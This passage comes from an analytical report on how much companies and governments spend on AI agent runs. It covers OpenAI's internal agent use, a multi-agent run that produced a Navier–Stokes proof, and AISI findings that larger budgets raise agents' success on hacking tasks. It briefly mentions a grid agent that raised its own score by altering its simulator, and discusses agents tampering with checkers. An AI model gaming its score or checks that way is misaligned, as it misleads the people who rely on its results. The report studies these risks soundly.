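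Landymore also repeats a report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month. In early March, Anthropic's revenue was running at $19 billion a year, according to Kahn, or about $1.6 billion a month, so one customer would have had to supply nearly a third of it. The report isn't impossible, since revenue was growing fast and Anthropic has a few very large customers, but it should carry little weight without a name or a date.

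These totals mix deliberate spending with waste. Accenture consultants have been looking for ways to stop non-technical staff from using up token budgets on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides, according to leaked audio that 404 Media obtained. Amazon has dropped the ranking that its staff were using throwaway tasks to climb, Gizmodo reported. This spending is unrelated to the value of the results, and managers can cut it without losing anything they want.

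Wasted spending still matters to the budget argument when it all goes into one task. An agent that nobody remembered to stop could put a lot of effort into a single goal that its deployer hardly values. The argument assumes that deployers stop paying when further gains become small, but they can do this only if someone tracks spending, and a company surprised by its monthly bill was not tracking it closely enough.

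There is some evidence that firms deliberately pay more when they expect better results. Fortune reported in September 2026 that businesses had paid nearly twice as much for Anthropic's tokens as for OpenAI's throughout the year. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, took this as a sign of pricing power, though one that was "wearing down" as OpenAI won customers on price. This premium is small compared with the differences in the table above, but it reflects only the price per token, and a firm with an important task can also buy far more tokens.

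None of these large bills comes with a named drug, trading strategy or security flaw attached, so they cannot show what a firm will pay for one result. The spending rule can still suggest where such payments are likely:

- In drug discovery, the result is worth a lot but the agent controls only part of the outcome. If a successful drug is worth $2 billion and b is just 0.002, so that a tenfold increase in spending adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of success, the best budget is still $4 million.
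- In trading, a firm learns quickly whether a strategy makes money, and with b = 0.05 it would spend $500,000 on one worth $10 million. The goal of making more profit has no natural end, so the firm could then start on the next strategy.
- In security, a bank or cloud provider that could lose $1 billion in a breach would pay $50 million for a search with the same b. It would pay far less if the agents found nearly all the flaws early.

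These values are illustrative, and those of real firms may be very different. One pharmaceutical company in the SemiAnalysis survey limits staff to $500 a month. That cap could mean that the company expects little from extra effort, or that it pays for its largest projects from a separate budget.

### Rivalry, prestige and other people's money

So far V has been the value of a result in itself. When two rivals want the same prize, what matters is being ahead, and each has to take account of what the other spends. In a standard economic model of contests, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one spends x and the other y on a prize worth V, the first gains

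V·x/(x + y) − x

When both rivals spend V/4, neither can do better by changing its own spending. For a $100 million prize, that is $25 million each, five times the budget under the logarithmic rule with b = 0.05. If both spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance of winning and save $22.5 million, but a rival that cut back alone would be less likely to win. With ten equal rivals, total spending reaches $90 million.

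Officials often justify AI spending in these terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued for AI Arsenal by saying that China has electricity, political will and no community resistance to data centers, according to DefenseScoop. In the court statement, Stanley said that limits on xAI's growth would impair the department's ability to "keep pace with adversaries". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, went further and said "We are pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence" in a statement published by the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name. Such statements help win funding, so they are better evidence of how officials justify the spending than of how much they would spend on one task.

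Prestige can raise spending even when there is no rival and no valuable result. Suhy writes that Army users who had signed up but used few tokens reportedly received emails encouraging them to use more. One official told Vincent about an order that staff not bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, which may be worth the cost. But the order then determines how much staff use AI, regardless of each document's value.

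In the formula, the person who chooses c also pays it. But an official spending public money, or an employee spending a firm's, bears almost none of the cost and may receive much of the credit. They would spend more than bV if nobody intervened. Finance departments and legislatures exist partly to prevent this, so even an enthusiastic agency can still run out of tokens before the year ends.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing a programme's spending with its results, which removes one source of pressure to stop. But it also makes effort more expensive. Michael said that secret and top-secret work cannot run on ordinary commercial clouds and needs specialized ones that are cut off from other networks and that only the government can use.

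### Limits that money does not quickly lift

For now, the supply of computing power limits many of the richest buyers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, kept using an Anthropic model after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The Next Web attributed this to a shortage of the chips needed to run advanced models on classified networks. Asked about the Iran war, Stanley said that his "biggest fear" was no longer the adversary but whether the department's computing could keep up with demand. Lehane likewise says that models improve within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to bring into use.

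Private buyers can face a similar obstacle. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that AI companies short of computing power preferred to limit everyone's use rather than raise prices. Under such a limit, a customer willing to pay ten times as much does not automatically get more. The expert expected prices to rise eventually, after which the scarce computing power would go to whoever valued it most.

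A shortage of computing does not necessarily make budgets more equal. Suppose an organisation has a fixed amount of computing K and several tasks with logarithmic returns and the same b. It gains most by dividing K among the tasks in proportion to their value. If K is only half of what the tasks would otherwise receive, the $100 million task gets $2.5 million and the $100 task gets $2.50, which is still a ratio of a million to one. An equal limit for every user, like the Army's, shrinks the ratio, but Suhy wants to replace that kind of management.

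Electricity and permits are slower to obtain than money. The court case in which Stanley gave evidence concerns 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that supply xAI's data centers. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the turbines, alleging that xAI installed them without the required permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the military's need for AI. Its intervention shows that a government can remove such obstacles in ways that ordinary deployers can't, though doing so also takes time.

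Some limits come from an organisation's own rules. The Pentagon, the richest organisation in this comparison, was giving at least some of its staff a weaker AI tool than they could buy for themselves. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use, gave no programming access and no way to build agents or connect the system to an inbox. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. DefenseScoop had reported in June that the department had created more than 100,000 agents customized for particular tasks, so access may vary between users, or the word "agent" may cover simple assistants.

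Deadlines also limit effort. Money can buy more agents to work in parallel, but each agent's steps still take time. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, ten thousand agents will finish it at most about ten times faster than one. A commander who needs a plan within the hour may therefore have no use for a larger budget, while a laboratory with a year to work on a problem can use both more agents and longer runs.

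Slow feedback from the real world is probably the hardest limit to overcome with money. An agent can propose a thousand drug candidates in a day, but a clinical trial still takes months or years to show whether one works. Extra effort before the trial can improve the choice of candidate, but after a point it only refines a guess. A new weapon also takes time to build and test. Michael hopes AI will speed up the creation of "digital twins", detailed simulations that show whether a design works before anyone builds it. An agent can try designs in a simulation as fast as its budget allows, but its score then comes from the simulator, and the grid agent raised its own score by altering a simulator.

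## AI companies that use their own models without spending caps

AI companies avoid many of the limits that governments and other firms face. They control large numbers of chips, can use a new model before it goes on sale, and don't pay list price for their own tokens. Researchers call a company's use of its own models for its own work "internal deployment". Most of the detailed figures on it come from OpenAI, which also sells the tools those figures cover.

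### How OpenAI's staff use agents

The fullest account is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It compares OpenAI's staff with two groups of outsiders, people on personal accounts and people on their employers' business accounts, using data up to June 11, 2026. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by type of task, so the researchers saw only anonymous totals. The study measures adoption as the share of people who used Codex among everyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days. The table's figure for staff adoption comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, which puts the share in August 2025 at roughly 40%.

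| | OpenAI staff | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex | nearly 98% | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of the group's output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

The few individuals who had taken up Codex used it heavily, which is why such a small share of users produced a sixth of the group's output. They were also giving it larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of a sample of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May, the share was 25.6%.

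OpenAI does not limit how much AI its staff may use. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* presents them as an example of how people might work once the barriers of cost, access, training and management support are mostly gone. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 32 times as many in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in the legal department. Part of this growth came from the switch from chatting to agents, which use far more tokens, so the amount of work that people hand over may have grown much less.

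On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents running day and night, and it had grown by nearly 88% since early April. In the same week, 28.6% of staff users had five or more agents working at once. These counts leave out agents that a script launches in batches. Very large runs probably start that way, so the largest efforts inside the company may use far more than 71 hours a day.

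I find the median more surprising than the top of the range. By the spending rule, an employee who pays nothing for tokens has a reason to keep adding effort as long as it improves the result. Yet in June the typical employee, with no cap and no bill, ran agents for less than a third of a working day. The limit was probably attention, since someone has to think of the tasks and read the results. This unexpectedly gives the budget argument some support, because ordinary use can stay modest even without a budget. But that support will weaken if agents come to need less supervision.

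The Next Web objected that every number in the study came from OpenAI, that nobody outside the company had checked them, and that tokens measure the resources used rather than the value of the results. It also faulted the study for not discussing whether OpenAI pushes its staff to use Codex. Johnston and colleagues do mention training sessions and a company-wide effort to adopt it, and they warn that OpenAI is not a typical organisation today.

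That is a good reason not to predict an ordinary firm's spending from OpenAI's. It matters less to the dispute about budgets, because the objection there concerns unusual deployers, and OpenAI is one. The criticism of tokens is stronger. Staff at Meta used tokens to climb a ranking, and a researcher who leaves agents running overnight on a poor idea also adds to the total. High token use is evidence that people bought a lot of effort, but they may have used much of it on things they hardly valued.

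### What the researchers' use would cost

By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and are based on the list prices that outside developers pay for tokens. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows the median rising from near zero in February to around $150 in June and around $600 by late August.

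The median OpenAI researcher's usage of $600 a day comes to $12,600 over a month of 21 working days. That is considerably more than the $7,205 per employee that the typical firm in the top 1% of Ramp's data spent in August. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's monthly total is about $147,000, or about 13,000 times the $11.38 per employee that Ramp recorded for the median firm in June. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* contrasted these sums with the caps at Uber. Uber's $1,500 a month would last the median OpenAI researcher two and a half working days, and the one at the 90th percentile less than two hours.

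The comparison is rough because Ramp averages over all of a firm's employees, while OpenAI counted only its research organisation, though that includes managers and people who build infrastructure. Ramp also counts actual payments.

Spending within the research organisation is also very unequal. A lognormal curve fitted to OpenAI's two figures has a log standard deviation of about 1.9, compared with 2.5 for the firms in Ramp's index. The 99th percentile on this curve is about $52,000 a day. Two points are again weak evidence for a whole curve, but one published bill suggests that the estimate is not absurd.

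Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, his 100 Codex agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a price of $1,305,088.81. That is about $43,500 a day for a team of three. The agents used about 20 billion tokens a day, as many as the Pentagon's Maven system used on its busiest day in the Iran war. OpenAI covers the cost and treats it as research into how people would build software if they didn't have to think about the price of tokens.

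daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* puts the bill at about $300,000 a month without "Fast Mode", a setting that delivers answers sooner at a higher price, so more than three quarters of the money paid for speed rather than extra work. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, merged duplicate reports, wrote fixes and attended meetings. Their work seems to have been constant maintenance of one product through many small jobs.

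Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, the company's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month and someone outside OpenAI uses more. Steinberger's total is six times the 100 billion figure. Either Altman was describing a different period, or OpenAI doesn't count the team's account as a single user's.

Most of the researchers' spending probably also went to jobs that a person was watching. By mid-August the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, or roughly one agent running around the clock per person at work. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. If someone corrects an agent every few hours and notices when its target is flawed, the agent is under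 less optimization pressure toward that target than you might infer from its token bill alone.

### What a token costs the company that makes it

OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run these agents, as the newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out. Like a government that owns its computer, OpenAI spends little extra cash on a run beyond electricity. The full cost is the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the chips could have done during the run.

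Suppose a company sells output tokens at $50 per million and spends $10 per million on running costs. If its chips would otherwise stand idle, a million tokens for its own agents cost it $10. If customers are waiting for every token it can produce, the same million costs $50, because the company spends $10 and also gives up the $40 profit from selling them. The cost can exceed the $50 list price if using the chips to train a much better model would be worth more to the company than selling tokens.

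An AI company can run its own models cheaply only when it has spare computing capacity. In that case, under the logarithmic rule, a company that pays $10 per million tokens instead of $50 should buy five times as much effort for a result of the same value.

In 2026 computing capacity was often short, which can limit an AI company's revenue, as Axios noted. OpenAI's own records also show that when one team cannot use its chips, they soon go to another. On August 7 the company restricted experiments with Astra, then unreleased, to more secure environments because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These chips were used for training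 experiments rather than for running agents, but both require chips.

When an AI company removes employee quotas, the people who start agent runs don't have to weigh them against other uses of the chips. That decision falls to whoever divides the chips between training, customers and staff. The company's total supply of chips still acts as a budget, but managers can put a large part of it into one task overnight if they want the result badly enough.

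### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI used its own models in roughly this way in September 2026, on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

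On August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1 its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set the half-trained model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. According to Axios, Altman later said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved the two problems, and told the public, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

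The agents worked in groups of different sizes. They could message others in their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to guess the answer in advance.

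OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that such a flow can break down even when no outside force acts on it. The company writes that this result was a surprise.

OpenAI now judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. When a further-trained version of the model became available, the company switched the agents to that version mid-run.

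Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts, so that one group could build on another's partial results. The group that eventually succeeded had received this help.

The agents reached a solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first ones started. The proof settles versions C and D by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can develop a singularity while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

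People chose which problems to include, when to move the agents, and which findings to pass on, and these choices affected the outcome. The run therefore shows what a company can do with many agents and active managers, and only partly what agents do when left alone.

It is also disputed how much credit OpenAI's effort deserves. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related equations for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. According to Scientific American, an OpenAI mathematician said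 that the company's Euler proof used an entirely different method from the pair's, while its full Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. If a useful hint did reach OpenAI, the company might not have succeeded on the same budget without it.

A deployer who hears that someone else's model has solved a problem has reason to expect more from each extra dollar, even if the rumor includes none of the mathematics. This raises b in the spending rule, and the best budget rises in proportion. Willison suggested that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

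### The size of the bill

If the roughly 10,000 agents in the group that found the solution had all worked the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 100 agent-years. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents into the group only after the Euler result. If the work on Euler began at the start and took 50 hours, the enlarged group had about 38 hours left, or about 43 agent-years of work.

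The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens, so that output would cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with the executives' "millions of dollars", although the two figures may not measure the same thing. The $6.5 million excludes the tokens the agents read, which Astra's list price puts at $10 per million, and customers might pay more for a model stronger than Astra. But OpenAI's running costs may be far below its list prices.

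Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison priced at $15 million. More than half of that output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of it went to the Euler result, which seems to have cost little. Nearly 100 agents worked on that result for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. If they produced tokens at the same rate as the agents in the main group, their output would have cost between $37,000 and $86,000 at list price, depending on which estimate of the main group's hours is right.

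The run cost $6.5 million, or $650 for each of its 10,000 agents. A single Salesforce employee can have a larger monthly allowance. The run was exceptional because so many agents worked on it and shared their findings, but many firms would approve $650 per agent without discussion. A per-agent spending limit would not have stopped it. To limit the effort put into a goal, a deployer has to cap total spending across all the agents working on it.

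OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money, so the prize cannot explain the expense. With b at 0.05, the airline's rule would justify spending $6.5 million only for a result worth at least $130 million. Publicity for the next model, or a victory over Anthropic, might be worth that much to OpenAI. But the company also describes the effort as an evaluation of its new model, and it would have spent something on evaluations anyway.

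Even so, OpenAI cut back work on the other famous problems once one looked more promising. The premise that deployers stop paying when further gains become small holds here too, but OpenAI spent millions of dollars more than an ordinary deployer would before cutting back.

### A goal with an end and a check

Several features made the run less dangerous than its size might suggest. OpenAI says it applied the same monitoring and isolation as in all its frontier model evaluations, and that the agents read a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one. But these are the company's own statements, and safeguards on internal models can be weaker than those on models for sale.

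The goal also helped, because a computer can check a Lean proof line by line, whereas a utility cannot easily tell whether its grid agent has made the grid safer or only improved its score. As long as the agents cannot tamper with the checker, they gain nothing from a persuasive but wrong argument. The formal statement still has to match the theorem people care about, so a small gap remains between the proxy and the aim. Once there was a correct proof, more work on the same theorem served no purpose.

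Much of the work AI companies want from their agents has no definite end. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its staff already use agents throughout the day to write research code and monitor training runs. Any model can be improved further, and a good test score may be misleading. If OpenAI gave 10,000 agents the goal of improving its next model, it could not count on the work ending by itself, and it could not rely on a computer to confirm that the improvement was real.

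A search for security flaws lies in between, because a working attack is easy to check but there is always another flaw to look for. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in the summer of 2026 to look for weaknesses in cryptography with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's prompts included the reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The company was deliberately telling the agent not to settle for a good-enough result, since stopping early, as a satisficer does, would have defeated the purpose of the search.

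### Ten proofs for very little

On August 1, five weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI showed that some hard results can be found without a huge budget. It published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal version of Astra had found. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a proof that some groups (a basic kind of object in algebra) lack soficity, a property mathematicians had thought every group might have. The model also wrote a Lean version of each argument.

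OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000", at the list price of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison read this as less than $2,000 per problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* took it as the total, or about $200 per problem, which fits OpenAI's wording better. On either reading, the output for the Navier–Stokes proof cost at least 3,000 times as much.

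The $2,000 covers only the successful attempts and leaves out the people who chose the problems and checked the results. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Senén Barro, who compared the figure to the price of a winning lottery ticket, which doesn't show how much the player spent on tickets in total. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium problem. But he added that it hadn't spent a lot on each problem and that "It’s possible to push test-time compute much further."

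The nature of the results may help explain the price. Mathematicians soon found that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI withdrew its statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One of the mathematicians, Stephen Miller, accused the company of plagiarism. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was more impressed and called the soficity argument "creative and at the same time elementary". He had been trying to make its strategy work since the paper came out. If a problem needs only a clever combination of existing ideas, a model trained on the literature may find it quickly, and a larger budget adds little.

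OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes only after it had followed Brown's suggestion and spent far more. By then it also had a better model, so the result does not prove that the extra spending made the difference. Fewer than 100 agents succeeded on the Euler equations, which suggests that the better model accounted for a good part of the success on Navier–Stokes. Separating the two effects would require testing the September model on an August budget or the August model with 10,000 agents.

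The cheap results are in one way more troubling for the budget argument than the expensive one. Only a handful of organisations could repeat the Navier–Stokes run, but almost any firm could afford $2,000 once a model like Astra went on sale in September. If that sum is enough to solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years, a small budget is weak evidence that an agent cannot do anything remarkable. The biggest spenders would also have an advantage only on tasks where small budgets fail.

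Outsiders cannot yet tell how common such tasks are. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on unsolved mathematics, notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. Without information about the failed attempts and their costs, outsiders cannot estimate how the chance of success rises with spending.

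## What larger budgets let agents do, and what small-budget tests miss

For hacking tasks, outsiders do have an estimate of how success rises with spending. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published it in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI ran agents on its private exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens and found that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. Under this logarithmic pattern, the best budget grows in proportion to the value of the task.

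The runs cost about $10 each on average, and always less than $60. The average is roughly what the median firm in Ramp's index spent per employee in June. So a budget that counts as large in a safety test can be affordable for an ordinary business and trivial for a government or an AI company.

### One long run or many short ones

A deployer can spend more on a task by letting one agent work for longer, or by starting several agents separately and keeping the best result. A longer run gives the agent time to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes, but it does little for an agent that has already made a fatal error or settled on a hopeless approach. A new attempt discards a bad start along with anything the agent learned in the last attempt, so it cannot finish a job that needs more steps than one attempt allows.

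Suppose a run of 2 million tokens succeeds one time in ten, because the agent only sometimes picks the right approach. Ten such runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. But if the job takes 30 million tokens, even a hundred of these short runs will all fail.

Many agent tasks seem to have a threshold of this kind. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. Nearly every run fails with far fewer tokens, and adding many more helps little. Thresholds differ widely between tasks, so a rising budget passes them one after another and the average success rate climbs smoothly.

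A 5% success rate could mean that agents have a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts would almost always succeed. It could also mean that agents always solve 5% of the tasks and never the others. In that case, repeating the same run wouldn't help with the unsolved tasks, but a longer run might. Thresholds make the second explanation more plausible.

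When an agent makes separate attempts at a problem, the deployer also has to choose among the answers. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, cites a study in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic checker, common ways of picking an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A deployer can check whether an exploit works by running it, but has no comparable test for finding the best of a thousand business plans.

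### AISI's experiments

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks. They recorded scores at every budget up to a high limit, instead of one score at a fixed budget. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model was told after each answer whether it was right (or, for health questions, how many points it had earned). It got no feedback in the other five. When the model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary.

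AISI added earlier results from two cyber tests. One is a set of 71 narrow tasks in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit of up to 100 million tokens.

Larger budgets clearly helped agents on both cyber tests. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

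The results on the public benchmarks varied much more. The table shows the models' average gain in points when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above what testers usually allow. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
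| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little because the benchmark's budget grew by less than half, and its rate of gain is not far below FrontierMath's. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely changed even though that benchmark's budget grew more than 600-fold.

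FrontierMath's rate corresponds to a b of about 0.05 in the spending rule, as in the earlier examples. A deployer should therefore spend around 5% of what a solution is worth on problems like these, and only about a hundredth as much on health questions. The FrontierMath estimate is rough, because the gain differed widely between models and the sample had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

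McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them found the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting.

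These results probably understate what a determined buyer could achieve, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple set-up for every model. They also didn't let separate runs share what they had learned, whereas OpenAI's agents did share what they had learned in the Navier–Stokes run.

### Longer tasks and the time horizon

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long took between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first.

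AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These rise much faster than the fitted curve. On that curve, going from an hour to a 40-hour week should multiply the tokens by 40 at most, which is not enough to get from millions to billions. The round figures may describe typical runs, which use far more tokens than the most efficient ones.

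An agent may use many tokens because its task is long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task, relative to the cost of human labor. The 30 million tokens for The Last Ones come to 1.5 million per hour of human work, which is in line with AISI's figure for an hour-long task. So using a thousand times as many tokens does not imply a thousandfold increase in optimization pressure on the goal.

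AISI summarises a model's ability with its 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes four times in five. On the narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best current models. If the horizon grows as a power k of the budget, a twentyfold increase in tokens and a sevenfold increase in the horizon give

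k = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

On this curve, each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by about 57%. A further thousandfold increase, to 50 billion tokens, would lengthen it 89-fold, to about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks. If costs rose in proportion, such a run would cost around $10,000, which is not much more than some OpenAI researchers use in a day.

That extension is a guess, because two budgets are enough to calculate an exponent but not to tell whether the curve bends. The exponent also differs between models. AISI reports that another recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range, which gives an exponent of 0.60 and, with the same extension, a 62-fold increase. To check either figure, testers would need many tasks that take a skilled person months.

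Token limits also seem not to be the only obstacle. If they were, a budget 20 times larger should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, given the relationship between tokens and human time. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents must have failed on many of the longer tasks for reasons that more tokens did not fix.

Some very long runs keep making progress. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

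### Where more effort stops helping

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But using ten separate runs instead of one long one raised the share of questions with at least one passing answer from 50% to 78%. The models produced better answers but could not reliably identify them. In the runs without feedback, they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

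Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 points to models' first-try score when the models learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points when they didn't. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

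METR saw a similar pattern when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress, but it was below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which depend more on judgement.

The biggest spenders can buy some of the missing feedback, for example by paying doctors to grade answers, but these checks are slower and more expensive than running code.

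More thinking can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. This is weak evidence about today's leading agents, because the models are small and the largest budget was about a three-thousandth of AISI's 50 million tokens.

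*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, finds that larger budgets bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually plateaus for models from every release period. It also estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model runs. A rich user can therefore get more out of an older model, but pays heavily to match a newer one. The largest useful budget has grown over time, however, so testers can infer little from an older model's plateau about where the next model's will be.

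### What a clean test result can miss

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase could take the model past the level at which a company or government would demand stronger safeguards, and a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss it.

Typical tests are still much smaller than the largest real runs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a research benchmark, allows each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, though text the agent rereads from a stored copy counts at a tenth of the normal rate. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, 2,600 times AISI's limit of 50 million, not counting the tokens they read.

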